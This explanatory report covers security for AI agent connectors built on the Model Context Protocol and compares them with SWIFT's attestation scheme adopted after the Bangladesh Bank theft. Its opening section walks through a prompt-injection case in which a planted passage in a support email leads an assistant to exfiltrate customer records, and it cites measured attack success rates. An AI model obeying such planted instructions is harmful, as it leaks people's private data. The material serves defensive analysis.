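# Security attestation for the tools and connectors that AI agents use

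## How AI agents use connectors, and how data is stolen through them

An AI agent is a language model that an application allows to take actions as well as write text. It can search a mailbox, look up a customer or send a message by calling outside software. A connector is the software that gives the agent access to an outside service or data source. Companies connect agents to their mail, files and customer records because an agent without these connections can do little office work. Attackers can use the same connections to steal data, because someone who gets the right text in front of the model can sometimes make it fetch private data and send it out. One possible safeguard, borrowed from banking, is to require everyone who builds or runs this software to formally declare that they have certain basic security measures in place. Whether such a rule would help depends first on how connectors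 work and who is in charge of each part.

### One tool call, from request to result

For example, an online shop's support staff might use an AI assistant with one connector to the support inbox, where customers' emails arrive as tickets, and another to the customer database. An employee asks the assistant whether the customer in ticket 4471 has had a refund yet.

The host is the application the employee types into. It runs the model, usually by sending text to a model provider's servers and getting text back. The model can only produce text, so it cannot open the inbox or the database itself. The host treats some of that text as requests to call a tool.

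Before the host passes the employee's question to the model, it requests a list of tools from each connector. The inbox connector lists `read_ticket` and `send_reply`; the database connector lists `find_customer`. Each tool comes with a tool definition: a name, a description in ordinary language, and the parameters it accepts, such as a ticket number. The host puts these definitions into the model's input along with the question. The model has little other information about the tools. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to connectors, points out that the model chooses a tool based on its description, which is free text and can contain anything its author writes.

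The model outputs a structured request to call `read_ticket` with the number 4471. The host can check this request against its own rules or show it to the employee for approval. The host then sends the request to the inbox connector with an access token, a string of characters that works like a visitor's pass.

The employee obtained the token earlier by logging in and agreeing to let the assistant read and answer tickets. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes how such a token is issued, used and checked. An authorization server, often the company's own login system, issues the token, and the host stores it and sends it with every call. Each time, the connector must check that the token was issued for it and that the token's scope, the list of permitted actions, covers the call. A token for the inbox therefore does not work for the database, and one that permits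 only reading cannot be used to delete. If the connector needs another service, it must obtain a separate token and may not pass on the one it received. The user consents only once, however, and the agent may still be acting on that consent hundreds of calls later, in situations nobody had in mind when the user clicked "approve".

The inbox connector returns the text of the ticket, and the host adds it to the model's input. The model uses the customer's address from the ticket to write its next request, which calls `find_customer`. The database connector checks its own token, runs the query and returns the record. The model's input now contains the question, the tool definitions, the ticket and the record as one long text. The model writes the answer, which is that the shop refunded the customer on 3 March, and the host displays it.

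### The Model Context Protocol

Hosts and connectors need a common format for these messages, usually the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol through which hosts find and call tools. A connector that uses MCP is called an MCP server. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published MCP in November 2024 and donated it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, which also manages widely used open-source projects such as Kubernetes. When the Model Context Protocol (2025) project announced the donation, it listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code among the hosts that supported MCP. By October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had 305 member organisations.

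Use of MCP has grown very fast. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of the protocol's software libraries in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million a month a year earlier. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of people or connectors, because automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly. Tool calls are a better guide. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that ChatGPT users' calls through MCP reached 98 times their January level by August, but it gives only the ratio, not the number of calls. Calls have grown partly because one request often triggers several. For example, when a user asks for help preparing for a meeting, the agent may check the calendar, the chat history, the mailbox and a shared drive.

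The protocol's largest revision so far came out on 28 July 2026. Under the earlier version, a host had to open a session with a remote connector, and every later request had to carry the session's identifier and reach the same running copy of the connector. In the new version, each request is complete in itself and any copy can answer it, so companies can run connectors like ordinary web services (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each web request must also name its method and tool in a header, so that a gateway on the company's network can block a call to `send_reply` without reading the request body.

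Authorization also became stricter. When an authorization server identifies itself in its response, the host must now verify that identity, and it may not reuse one authorization server's credentials with another. The changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026) also marks sampling for eventual removal. This feature lets a connector send its own prompts to the host's model. These changes tighten control over who may call what, but the model still reads definitions and results as text, which is the step attackers exploit.

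That step also exists without MCP. A plugin for one assistant has the same parts, which are a description for the model to read, a credential, a call and a result. So does an ordinary integration in which the host's programmers call a service's API (its interface for other programs) directly.

### Prompt injection and exfiltration

Prompt injection means placing text in material the model reads so that the model follows an attacker's instructions. Exfiltration means moving private data to someone not entitled to it.

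Suppose a stranger emails the shop's support address. The email begins as an ordinary complaint about a late parcel, but a later passage, written like an internal notice, says that whoever handles the ticket should look up several other customers and include their details in the reply. The next morning, an employee asks the assistant to work through the new tickets. The host calls `read_ticket`, which adds the complaint and the passage to the model's input. If the model treats the passage as an instruction, it requests `find_customer` several times and then `send_reply`, and the stranger receives the other customers' records in the body of the reply.

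Every component worked as its makers intended. The inbox connector delivered a genuine ticket and sent a reply to its author. Both tokens were valid and covered the calls. The attacker needed only an address that the shop publishes on its website. They had no password and ran no code on the shop's machines.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, calls the combination that makes such a theft possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. In the shop, the database supplies the private data, and the inbox supplies the other two, since anyone may write to it and it can write to anyone. Without the inbox, a stranger could not use the database connector to steal data. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) concluded in a March post on tool annotations (the labels a publisher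 uses to describe what a tool does) that because users freely mix tools from several servers, the risk depends on the whole session and cannot be judged from any one connector. They cite researchers who built a chain of this kind from a calendar invitation, a calendar connector and a tool that runs code. They add that an agent with an unrestricted ability to run code faces the same danger whether that ability came through MCP or with the host.

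The model cannot reliably tell the planted passage from a real instruction because both arrive in a single sequence of text. The host can label one part as the user's words and another as a tool result, but while training makes the model likely to follow those labels, no code enforces them. Language models have no equivalent of the safeguard that older software uses against a similar problem. A programmer who queries a database can send the command and the customer's input through separate channels, and the database will then never run the input as a command.

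Support work makes the problem harder because tickets are full of legitimate requests. When a customer writes "Please send the invoice to my new address", the data contains an instruction that the assistant is supposed to act on. If the assistant ignored everything in a ticket that looked like an instruction, it would be useless to the shop.

Warning the model also doesn't help much. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) tested three models in a setup where an attacker controlled one connector and tried to misuse another. The attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time. After the researchers told the models never to pass data between connectors without the user's explicit confirmation, 47.2% still succeeded. They also compared MCP with direct function calls to the same tools, using the same hostile text. Across all kinds of attack, the success rate was 52.8% with MCP and 26.4% with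 direct calls. The models date from 2024, so none of these rates describes a current product, and the size of the gap may have changed along with the protocol. But the direct integrations also failed about a quarter of the time, and a security rule for MCP servers alone would not cover them.

### Who controls what

Four kinds of participant had a hand in the reply that reached the stranger.

| Participant | In the shop's case | What it controls |
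|---|---|---|
| Host maker | The company that makes the assistant | What the model reads; when a user must approve a call; whether data from one connector may go into a call to another |
| Connector publisher | The makers of the inbox and database connectors | The tool definitions and the code behind them; the checks on tokens and inputs |
| Directory keeper | The operator of the catalogue where the shop found the connectors | Which connectors appear, on what conditions, and when they come down |
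| Deploying organisation | The shop | Which connectors it combines; which accounts and scopes they get; what its staff must approve |

The host maker has the most choice, because MCP leaves the main safeguards on that side optional. Under the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a person "should" always be able to refuse a tool call, and hosts "should" show users what a call contains before sending it, but neither is required. A host maker can also stop data from one connector reaching another. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, a complete block reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 61.3% to 8.7%, but it also reduced the share of tasks that the agents completed from 94.2% to 61.8%. When the host instead asked the user each time, 31.7% of attacks succeeded and the agents completed 87.4% of their tasks. These requests would often interrupt staff at a support desk that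 handles hundreds of tickets a day, and staff who approve them without reading lose the protection.

The specification is firmer for connector publishers, who must validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize what their tools return. But other people cannot easily check whether they do. A publisher can label a tool as read-only when it deletes files, so hosts must treat such labels as untrusted unless they trust the publisher. A publisher can also change its list of tools after a user has connected. Publishers now write more of what the model reads, too. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) describes "skills", written guidance for longer tasks that a connector supplies alongside its tools. Claude loads a skill when it needs one, and the text changes whenever the publisher updates the server. This is convenient for honest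 publishers, but it also gives a dishonest publisher, or a thief who has broken into an honest one's server, a longer text in which to hide instructions.

Connector directories vary enormously in size. Claude's listed more than 950 connectors in July 2026, and millions of people used them every day, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The official MCP Registry is far larger. *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, from the independent tracker AgentMarketIndex, counted about 78,000 listings in early December, nearly all of them from the registry. The tracker found no download figures for two thirds of the listings. Among the rest, ten accounted for about 65% of installs over 30 days. This count is rough and leaves out connectors that run only on their publisher's servers, which don't need installing. Still, it suggests that a small group of publishers have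 very many users, while many others have few or none.

The shop itself chose to connect a public inbox to a private database. It could have limited the database token to the customer whose ticket was open, or required an employee to approve every outgoing email that contained a customer record. In larger companies, an administrator can now authorise a connector once for all staff, so a single careless decision can affect all of them. Some firms already distinguish between connectors by origin. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Uber scrutinises connectors from outside the company much more rigorously than those it builds itself.

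One company may fill several of these roles. Anthropic makes a host and keeps a directory, and large technology firms often build both hosts and connectors. A small shop fills only one role and depends on work by the others that it can't inspect. For example, it can't see how the inbox connector's publisher protects its servers, and the publisher can't see how much access the shop has given its assistant. Tokens determine who has permission and logs record what happened, but *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) observes that a log is only as trustworthy as the party who kept it.

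An attestation is a participant's formal statement that it meets stated controls. After thieves sent false payment orders from Bangladesh Bank in 2016, the SWIFT payment-messaging network began requiring one from its member banks every year. Could a similar duty on host makers, connector publishers, directory keepers and deploying organisations protect connectors against prompt injection and data theft?

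## How SWIFT's attestation scheme works

SWIFT (the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication) is a Belgian cooperative, owned and controlled by its users, that carries payment instructions between financial institutions. According to the National Bank of Belgium's *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services* (2024), SWIFT had about 11,800 users in more than 200 countries, and they sent an average of 47.6 million messages a day in 2023. Only the instructions pass through SWIFT, while the money moves between accounts that banks hold with one another. SWIFT's authentication shows the receiving bank which member's system a message came from, but it can't show who was operating that system.

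### The theft from Bangladesh Bank

Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, keeps dollars in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and moves them by SWIFT message. On 29 January 2015, a supposed job seeker emailed 16 addresses at the bank, asking for work and linking to a résumé. According to an FBI affidavit of June 2018, published by the US Department of Justice, at least three of the bank's computers had tried to download the linked file within four weeks, and by March the attackers had moved further into the network and installed a backdoor, a hidden program that let them transfer files and run software from outside. The backdoor disguised its traffic as ordinary encrypted web traffic, which many intrusion detection systems ignore.

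The attackers then took almost a year to prepare. In May 2015 someone opened accounts in the Philippines in the names of people who did not exist. On 29 January 2016 the attackers moved from the computer with the backdoor to a system called SWIFTLIVE, which ran the bank's gateway to the SWIFT network. They needed several attempts to log in, and in one they apparently used by mistake the name of a South American currency exchange they were also attacking.

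Das and Spicer, who investigated the theft for Reuters in 2016, saw reports by the security company FireEye that someone had obtained a SWIFT operator's credentials and installed six types of malware. FireEye dated the first test log-ins slightly earlier, to 24 January. A Bangladeshi police forensics expert told the reporters that the bank had no firewall and connected its SWIFT-linked computers with second-hand $10 switches.

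The attackers sent 35 false orders, totaling $951 million, late in the evening Dhaka time on Thursday 4 February, just before the Bangladeshi weekend. The New York Fed rejected all 35 because they didn't name the correspondent banks, the intermediaries through which the money had to travel. The attackers corrected the format and sent the orders again, and five, worth $101 million, went through automatically.

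The orders should have looked strange to the New York Fed because most of the recipients were individuals. Bangladesh Bank had sent 285 payment instructions in the eight months to January, none of them to an individual. But the Fed usually looked for unusual patterns a day after the request. Luck helped save the rest of the money. The address of the receiving bank in the Philippines contained the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions, and the match led Fed staff to examine the orders more closely.

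In Dhaka, malware had disabled the printer that produced a paper record of every SWIFT message. The official on duty on Friday took this for an ordinary fault. Staff first saw the false orders, and the Fed's questions about them, at about 12:30 on Saturday. They emailed, called and faxed the New York Fed, using contact details that nobody there monitored at weekends. The Fed did not tell Bangladesh Bank until Monday evening, New York time, that it had alerted the correspondent banks. A payment of $20 million to Sri Lanka had come back because of a spelling mistake, but $81 million had gone to four accounts in the Philippines and on into the casino industry. Most of it was still missing in 2018. In November 2026 the investigation report in the Bangladeshi criminal case was delayed for the hundredth time, according to the news site bdnews24.com (2026).

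In the FBI's account, the attackers sent authenticated messages from the right machine, just as a bank employee would have, and never had to break into SWIFT's own network. SWIFT's chief executive at the time, Gottfried Leibbrandt, stressed this in a speech in Brussels on 24 May 2016, which the trade magazine TMI printed in *SWIFT CEO reveals Customer Security Programme at Industry Conference* (2016). He said that SWIFT knew of at least two other cases in which thieves had used the same method. Bangladesh Bank claimed that SWIFT's errors had left the bank open to the attack, which SWIFT denied.

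SWIFT had a problem it couldn't solve by improving its own network. Its members run the messaging software on their own computers, and other banks act on the messages it creates. Leibbrandt said SWIFT could not secure its customers' systems for them, and added that "we are not a regulator, and we are not a policeman".

### The control framework

In the speech, Leibbrandt announced a five-part Customer Security Programme. SWIFT would collect and share more information about attacks, tighten security requirements for the software customers run, write better guidelines and audit frameworks, help banks spot unusual payments, and certify outside service providers. The yearly declaration, which he did not mention, came in 2017, when SWIFT published a list of required measures (the Customer Security Controls Framework) and then a policy on attesting to them. SWIFT announced in *Enhancing security;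 increasing transparency* that every user had to submit its first attestation by the end of December 2017.

The framework covers the computers, people and procedures that a user needs to exchange SWIFT messages. SWIFT's *Understand Controls* lists three objectives for the controls: "secure your environment", "know and limit access" and "detect and respond". The objectives break down into seven principles. Under the second objective, for example, a user must protect credentials from theft and give each employee only the rights that the job requires.

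Some controls are mandatory and together form the baseline, while others are advisory, meaning SWIFT recommends them and may later require them. SWIFT publishes a new version of the controls every July, a year before it takes effect, and users have until the end of the following year to attest to it. This gives them up to 18 months to buy equipment, change procedures and train staff. SWIFT also introduces new controls as advisory first, so most users have seen a requirement well before they have to meet it. It can issue an emergency version if a threat is urgent, but rarely does. The central banks that oversee SWIFT and the groups that represent its members in each country take part in the yearly review.

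The number of mandatory controls has grown steadily. *SWIFT's Customer Security Program* (Dhavase, 2022) gives the figures for the first version and for 2021, Open Security Architecture's *SWIFT Customer Security Controls Framework v2024* gives the figures for 2024, and Deloitte's *80% of major financial institutions failed their initial 2025 Swift CSP assessment* gives the figures for 2026.

| Version | Mandatory | Advisory | Total |
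|---|---|---|---|
| First (2017) | 16 | 11 | 27 |
| 2021 | 22 | 9 | 31 |
| 2024 | 25 | 7 | 32 |
| 2026 | 26 | 6 | 32 |

The list has grown by only five controls but its mandatory part has grown by ten, so SWIFT has raised its demands largely by making advisory controls mandatory. In the 2024 version, it made control 2.8, which covers critical work that users outsource, mandatory because more users were relying on outside suppliers and cloud computing. Dhavase, a security consultant, considers this gradual start one of the scheme's main lessons for other industries, because a short first list wins people over and its early results make it easier to ask for more.

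Three of the controls show what a user actually has to do.

**Control 1.1** requires a user to protect its SWIFT systems from other parts of its network that an attacker may already have entered. Microsoft's *Details of the SWIFT CSP-CSCF v2022 Regulatory Compliance built-in initiative* gives this objective in the wording of the 2022 version. The usual method is a "secure zone", an isolated part of the network for the machines that handle SWIFT messages. The zone may contain other systems, but according to a copy of the 2022 text on SECURITM's website, the user must protect those to the same standard because machines inside the zone may communicate freely. A working secure zone would have obstructed the attackers at Bangladesh Bank, who moved across the network from an infected office computer to SWIFTLIVE.

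**Control 4.2, multi-factor authentication.** Operators must log in with something more than a password, such as a code from a separate device, so a thief can't get in with a stolen password alone. This is directly relevant to the credentials stolen in Dhaka, although an attacker who controls an operator's computer may still be able to act once the operator has logged in.

**Control 2.4** covers data travelling from a bank's back office to the SWIFT system. A payment usually starts in the bank's accounting or payment software. If an attacker changes the amount or recipient on the way, the SWIFT system will send a false order with a genuine signature. Users must therefore encrypt this traffic, either end to end or on each leg of the route. The control was advisory for years and became mandatory in the 2026 version, but only for new connections. SWIFT expects to extend it to older ones in 2028,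 according to *Swift Customer Security Programme v2026*, a guide by BDO, an accounting firm that carries out assessments.

The 2026 version also extends the list to the software a bank uses to pass payments automatically to a service provider's SWIFT link. SWIFT calls this software a "customer client connector", a term unrelated to AI agents. usd AG's *Update to the SWIFT Customer Security Controls Framework* (2025) lists 14 controls that now apply to it, from security updates to logging. The back office remains largely outside the scheme, so a thief who enters a false payment in a bank's accounting system, before it reaches the protected machines, will meet far fewer of these controls.

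SWIFT has not added controls specifically for AI. BDO reports that SWIFT has responded to the most advanced AI systems by pressing users to apply the existing controls faster and more consistently, since attackers can now find and exploit weaknesses more quickly.

### One bank's year

A medium-sized bank that reaches SWIFT through a service provider might go through the 2026 cycle as follows. Its accounting software writes payment orders to a file, and a small program sends the file to the provider several times a day.

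The bank first works out its architecture type, which determines the controls that apply to it. SWIFT defines five types, based on how a user connects and which components it runs itself, and provides a decision tree for choosing between them. Until 2025 this bank attested as type B, in which users have the fewest components of their own to protect. BDO explains that only organisations whose staff enter every payment by hand on a screen can still attest as type B. A program sends this bank's orders, so the bank is now type A4 and must secure the machine that runs the program.

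The bank has known the 2026 requirements since July 2025, when SWIFT published them. Over the winter, its security team compares them with the controls the bank has in place. The team finds, say, that staff can log in to the file-transfer machine with only a password and that nobody reviews the machine's logs. It fixes both problems. It also asks the service provider for evidence of the provider's controls, because the bank remains responsible for work it outsources and is also in breach if the provider falls short.

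In the summer the bank's internal auditors carry out the assessment. They check whether every mandatory control for type A4 is suitably designed and whether the bank has put it in place. Deloitte reports that it carried out more than 200 assessments in 2025, and that 80% of large financial institutions failed at first but only 10% still failed after making repairs. Deloitte sells this service and its clients are not a random sample, but the drop suggests that much of the value of an assessment comes from the repairs users make before they attest.

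The bank can submit its attestation between 1 July and 31 December through a web application called KYC-SA. "KYC" stands for "know your customer", the banking term for checking whom one does business with. The bank states whether it complies with each control. For any control it doesn't yet meet, SWIFT's *Customer Security Programme* tells it to give a date for the fix and update the attestation afterwards. The bank must name the department or company that did the assessment, but it may omit the lead assessor's name. A bank that is new to SWIFT must complete this process before it sends its first message.

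Other users can now see that the attestation exists, but not what is in it. For example, a larger bank that holds a euro account for this bank has to request the details through the same application, and the smaller bank decides whether to share them. If it agrees, the larger bank can see which controls its customer complies with. It may respond to a gap by asking for more evidence, watching the customer's payments more closely or postponing a new service. The rules let users refuse these requests, but a refusal may well make a cautious counterparty more suspicious.

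Every year, SWIFT also picks some users at random for an external assessment of what they have declared. It is more likely to choose users it considers risky, such as those that do not comply. A bank that is chosen can't use its own auditors, and it must finish the assessment by 31 December of the year SWIFT requests it.

### From self-attestation to independent assessment

For the first few years, users could self-attest to whatever they believed to be true. A bank could declare that it met all the controls without anyone outside its security team looking at them, so a counterparty reading the attestation had to rely on the bank's own claim. Dhavase sees an advantage in this because users had time to put the controls in place and get used to reporting on them before anybody examined their work.

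In mid-2021 SWIFT introduced its Independent Assessment Framework, whose stated purpose was to make attestations more accurate. Since then, someone independent of the people running the controls has had to check every attestation. A user can still submit an unchecked attestation, but SWIFT treats it as non-compliant even if every answer is correct.

Independent assessors can come from inside the bank. Large banks commonly divide risk management into three lines of defence: the people who run the systems and their security, the risk and compliance staff who set and monitor limits, and internal audit. SWIFT's *Perform an Independent Assessment* allows assessors from the second or third line, or from a separate team that the bank puts together for the purpose. Nobody may assess their own work or controls they helped design. The assessor must have experience with a recognised security standard,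 and the team's leader must hold a professional certificate. SWIFT gives internal, external and mixed teams equal standing, and by the end of 2023 users with an independent assessment were split about equally between internal and external assessors.

SWIFT allows internal teams partly to keep down cost and effort. *Helping customers strengthen their cyber defences* notes that SWIFT asks for an assessment, not a full audit, which would cost more and take longer. According to BDO, an auditor tests whether controls worked throughout a past period, while an assessment is a lighter review with less strict rules on testing and reporting. An assessor might therefore confirm that the bank requires a second factor at log-in without establishing that it did so every day of the year. Internal auditors also already know the bank's systems, but they work for the same management as the security team, and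 management may prefer a clean result. An earlier SWIFT page, *Independent assessment*, advised users to protect internal assessors from undue influence, for example by giving them a separate reporting line.

An attestation can also be based on older work than its date suggests. An assessor may rely on the previous year's assessment if neither the bank's systems nor the relevant controls have changed significantly, but not two years in a row. Users may also rely on certain outside audit reports. BDO calculates that an attestation submitted on 24 December 2026 could use a report on a period that ended on 30 June 2025, almost 18 months earlier.

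The new rule created a market for assessors. According to the National Bank of Belgium, their results varied in form and quality, the scope of their work tended to expand, and costs overran. Customers asked SWIFT for a list of assessors they could trust, and SWIFT responded by launching a certification programme in mid-2023. Assessment firms could register from November of that year, the exam opened in January 2024, and the first certified assessors began work that July. SWIFT required participating firms to employ at least two people who had passed the exam.

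Certified assessors use standard report templates and estimates of how much effort an assessment should take, which are meant to keep the price down. SWIFT also checks the quality of external certified assessors' work. Banks can have their own internal assessors certified as well. Users can satisfy the rules with either a certified or an uncertified assessor. According to SWIFT's *Become a CSP Certified Assessor*, an attestation that a certified assessor has checked carries a special label in KYC-SA, so counterparties can tell which kind of assessor was used.

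### What happens to users who do not comply

SWIFT's main sanction is to tell others. In *Submit KYC-Security Attestation*, it reserves the right to report a user that

- has no valid attestation, because it never submitted one or let it expire;
- does not meet the mandatory controls;
- did not have an independent assessment;
- connects through a service provider that does not comply; or
- did not complete an external assessment that SWIFT ordered.

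An earlier version of this list, in SWIFT's *Attest to increase community transparency*, lacked the point about independent assessment.

SWIFT reports banks and other supervised institutions to their supervisors. A dedicated application shows supervisors in real time which of their institutions have fallen short. Some users, such as an industrial company that uses SWIFT to manage its accounts at several banks, have no financial supervisor. For these users, SWIFT reserved the right to inform the counterparties they exchange messages with, as it explained in *Updates to the Policy provide further clarity and additional information*.

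SWIFT's published list of consequences does not include disconnection. BDO tells its clients that a user who submits a non-compliant attestation will not lose access to the network. Counterparties can see the user's status, and the supervisor learns of it. Submitting nothing is worse because it breaches the user's contract with SWIFT, but BDO names no penalty for that breach. The scheme withholds access only from new users, who can't go live until they have attested.

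SWIFT considered going further. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Leibbrandt told the Financial Times in May 2016 that if a bank's security around SWIFT was not in order, "we could cut you off, you shouldn't be on the network", though he saw arguments on both sides. The Global Treasurer's *SWIFT threat to weed out weakest links* (2016) also described him as considering suspending the most vulnerable members. Such a threat would have given banks a much stronger reason to comply. But a bank can hardly make international payments without SWIFT, so cutting it off would also hurt its customers. The threat might also have tempted weak banks to hide their security gaps, whereas the present rules let a bank admit a gap, set a date for closing it and stay connected.

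The consequences of a report therefore depend on what its recipient does. A supervisor may have legal powers that SWIFT lacks, and can order a bank to improve its security. In 2024, however, the National Bank of Belgium wrote that supervisors were using the attestation data less than the central banks overseeing SWIFT had hoped. SWIFT had found it hard to identify the right authorities and connect them to the application, because several may share responsibility for one country.

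## Did SWIFT's scheme reduce fraud?

Reported fraud over the SWIFT network has fallen a great deal since the theft from Bangladesh Bank. According to SWIFT, from the start of 2021 until at least the end of 2023 no customer reported that thieves had sent a false message from its systems. The attestation scheme may have helped, but SWIFT and its customers introduced several other defences in the same years, and the published figures don't compare customers that had the required controls with customers that lacked them.

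### How many users attest and comply

Participation has been high from the start. SWIFT announced that 89% of customers, who sent over 99% of the network's messages, had attested by the first deadline in December 2017. According to Euromoney's *Swift customers step up to standards*, customers had to declare how far they complied at that point but did not yet have to comply fully.

SWIFT reported an attestation rate of 94% for 2018, and Treasury News Network's *SWIFT publishes 2019 attestation rate for Customer Security Controls Framework* gives 91% for 2019. The rates for 2020 and 2021 come from SWIFT's *Unlocking the value of your counterparties' CSP attestation data* and *Cybersecurity is a community effort* (2022). Those for 2022 and 2023 come from the National Bank of Belgium, which leads the central banks' oversight of SWIFT.

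| End of year | Valid attestation (share of all customers) | All mandatory controls met (share of those attesting) | Independent assessment (share of those attesting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 89% | no figure | not yet required |
| 2018 | 94% | no figure | not yet required |
| 2019 | 91% | no figure | not yet required |
| 2020 | 89% | no figure | not yet required |
| 2021 | 89% | no figure | over 94% |
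| 2022 | 87% | 79% | 96% |
| 2023 | 86% | 84% | 93% |

For 2023, the National Bank of Belgium wrote that 86% of customers had a valid attestation, "with 84 % indicating compliance with all mandatory controls". The 84% is almost certainly a share of those who attested, not of all customers. If it were a share of all customers, 98% of those attesting would have declared full compliance, compared with 79% a year earlier, and the bank would hardly have described the level as in line with previous years. If the 84% covers only those who attested, about 72% of all customers, or 8,500 out of 11,800, declared that they met every mandatory control. The other 3,300 either admitted a gap or had no valid attestation.

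The 93% with an independent assessor must also be a share of those attesting, since only 86% of customers attested. It was three points lower than in 2022, possibly because the 2023 version of the controls exempted users that only receive messages. SWIFT had found more than 1,100 active users of this kind, for which a yearly assessment was expensive and did little to prevent fraud.

Users with independently assessed attestations sent 99% of the traffic in 2023. This is a poor measure of how well the network is protected, because thieves look for weak banks rather than busy ones. SWIFT's *Three years on from Bangladesh* (2019) found that every target in the attacks it covered, from 2018 and early 2019, was a smaller bank, measured by daily cross-border transactions. Roughly 2,400 users account for the remaining 1% of traffic. Some of them send nothing, but others may be the kind of bank that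 thieves prefer.

These figures stop at the end of 2023. In a summary of the central bank's 2025 report, the bank's IT risk analyst Vincent Versluys gives no newer attestation rates, but describes a new Belgian law that makes the overseers' requirements for SWIFT legally enforceable.

### What the stricter rules changed

The share of users who attest has stayed near 90%, though it has fallen by eight points since 2018. Dhavase reports that 77% of users submitted their compliance reviews at the start and 96% by July 2020. These are probably not attestation rates, because *SWIFT Customer Security Programme* (Dazard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2021), a set of slides by SWIFT staff, gives the same two numbers as average compliance across the controls, 77% in January 2018 and 96% in January 2020.

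Users did, however, report having many more of the controls in place. In January 2018, 52% said they met the control with the lowest compliance. A year later, the lowest rate for any control was 86%, and the average had risen from 77% to 94%. That year, SWIFT had begun requiring users to comply with the mandatory controls as well as submit a declaration. The increase is the clearest sign in SWIFT's figures that the requirement changed what banks did, or at least what they said they did, since independent checks were not required until 2021.

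It is harder to tell what happened when the checks began. The attestation rate was 89% both in the last year without compulsory assessment and in the first year with it, so the extra work did not drive many users away. SWIFT published no rate of full compliance for 2020 to compare with later ones, and the averages for single controls are not enough to work it out. In January 2021, average compliance across 19 mandatory controls was 97%, and the lowest rate for any one control was 93%. If every non-compliant user had lacked just one control, 57% of users would have fallen short, leaving 43% fully compliant. If the same few users had lacked many controls, full compliance could have been as high as 93%.

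The National Bank of Belgium wrote that the 79% for 2022 was in line with 2020 and 2021. It used the same phrase a year later for a five-point rise, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that declared compliance did not fall sharply once somebody had to check it. Most of the earlier declarations may have been true. The checks may also have been too light to expose false ones, especially as about half the users chose internal assessors. Or users may have fixed the problems that assessors found and then attested, as many of Deloitte's clients did in 2025.

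Meanwhile, SWIFT increased the number of mandatory controls from 19 in 2020 to 24 in 2023, so a user that declared full compliance in both years declared compliance with five more controls in 2023.

### Fraud before and after 2021

The claim that fraud has stopped comes from SWIFT, and its overseers made it public. In its report on 2022, the National Bank of Belgium wrote that 2021 and 2022 were the first such period since the programme began in which nobody sent fraudulent messages over the network. It added that customers reported no cases of any kind in 2022, and said this showed that the programme worked. A year later, the bank made a more careful claim, that customers had reported no incidents with a fraudulent message since the beginning of 2021. SWIFT promises on its current programme page that the controls reduce the risk of fraud, but it gives no incident count there and so does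 not extend the claim to 2024 or later.

The years before 2021 were very different. In 2018 SWIFT began working more closely with antivirus companies and incident response teams, and together they found that intruders had broken into the systems of a number of banks. SWIFT reported that in most cases the intruders had taken over staff computers but had not yet reached the payment systems. In fewer cases they sent false payment orders, many of which other banks stopped. In the most recent of these cases, they sent about ten orders within two hours.

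The thieves also changed their methods. Until early 2018, a single false order was typically for $10 million or more. The average then fell to between $250,000 and $2 million, presumably because smaller payments are less likely to set off fraud detection. Bangladesh Bank's attackers struck just before a weekend, but in more recent cases thieves sent orders during working hours, when the orders could blend in with ordinary payments, and collected the money within hours.

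Dhavase reports, citing SWIFT's own monitoring, that the amount of money that thieves targeted fell to about a third of its earlier level after the programme began. Part of that fall may reflect the thieves' switch to smaller orders, which is not evidence of better security at the banks. According to the Mail & Guardian, the vast majority of the targeted money was also being recovered. Recovery limits the damage, but it happens only after a false order has gone out.

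*Keeping the SWIFT network secure* (Buchholz, 2022) cites a survey of 200 banks by Eastnets in the summer of 2019. Four fifths had experienced at least one attempt at SWIFT-related fraud since 2016, and two thirds thought attempts had become more frequent. Eastnets sells fraud protection, so it has an interest in high numbers, and "attempt" can cover anything from a suspicious email to a false order. Still, the survey and SWIFT's own cases suggest that attacks continued for more than a year after most banks had first attested.

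This timing weakens the case for independent assessment in particular, because incidents with fraudulent messages stopped at the beginning of 2021, almost a year before the first independently assessed attestations were due. Some banks may have fixed weaknesses early because they expected an assessor, and the assessments may have helped keep incidents at zero later, but the assessments can hardly explain most of the first quiet year. The controls that banks had declared in 2018 could have taken effect with a delay, as the last weak banks caught up, but the same delay would have given every other defence time to work.

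### Other explanations

Suppose an intruder takes over an employee's computer at a small bank and plans to send ten false payment orders. The secure zone that the scheme requires may keep the intruder away from the SWIFT system. An antivirus company may recognise the malware, so that SWIFT can warn the bank in time. Screening software may hold the orders because the bank has never paid anyone in that country. If all of these fail, the bank that receives the orders may find them odd and ask before it pays. The small bank keeps its money in each case, but the false orders cross the network only in the last one.

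Detection by other banks in the chain can therefore explain why thieves earned less in 2018 and 2019, when SWIFT credited those banks with stopping many false orders. It cannot directly explain why customers reported no false orders from 2021 onward, but thieves could have given up the crime because detection had made it unprofitable.

Shared threat intelligence is a stronger rival to attestation as an explanation for any reduction in fraud, because it can stop an attack before any message goes out. SWIFT said its work with antivirus companies and incident responders allowed targeted banks to be identified quickly, in most cases before the thieves had sent any messages. Because this work and the attestations are both part of the Customer Security Programme, it is easy to credit the attestations with the whole programme's success. But a warning about an intruder in its network helps a bank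 whether or not it has submitted an attestation.

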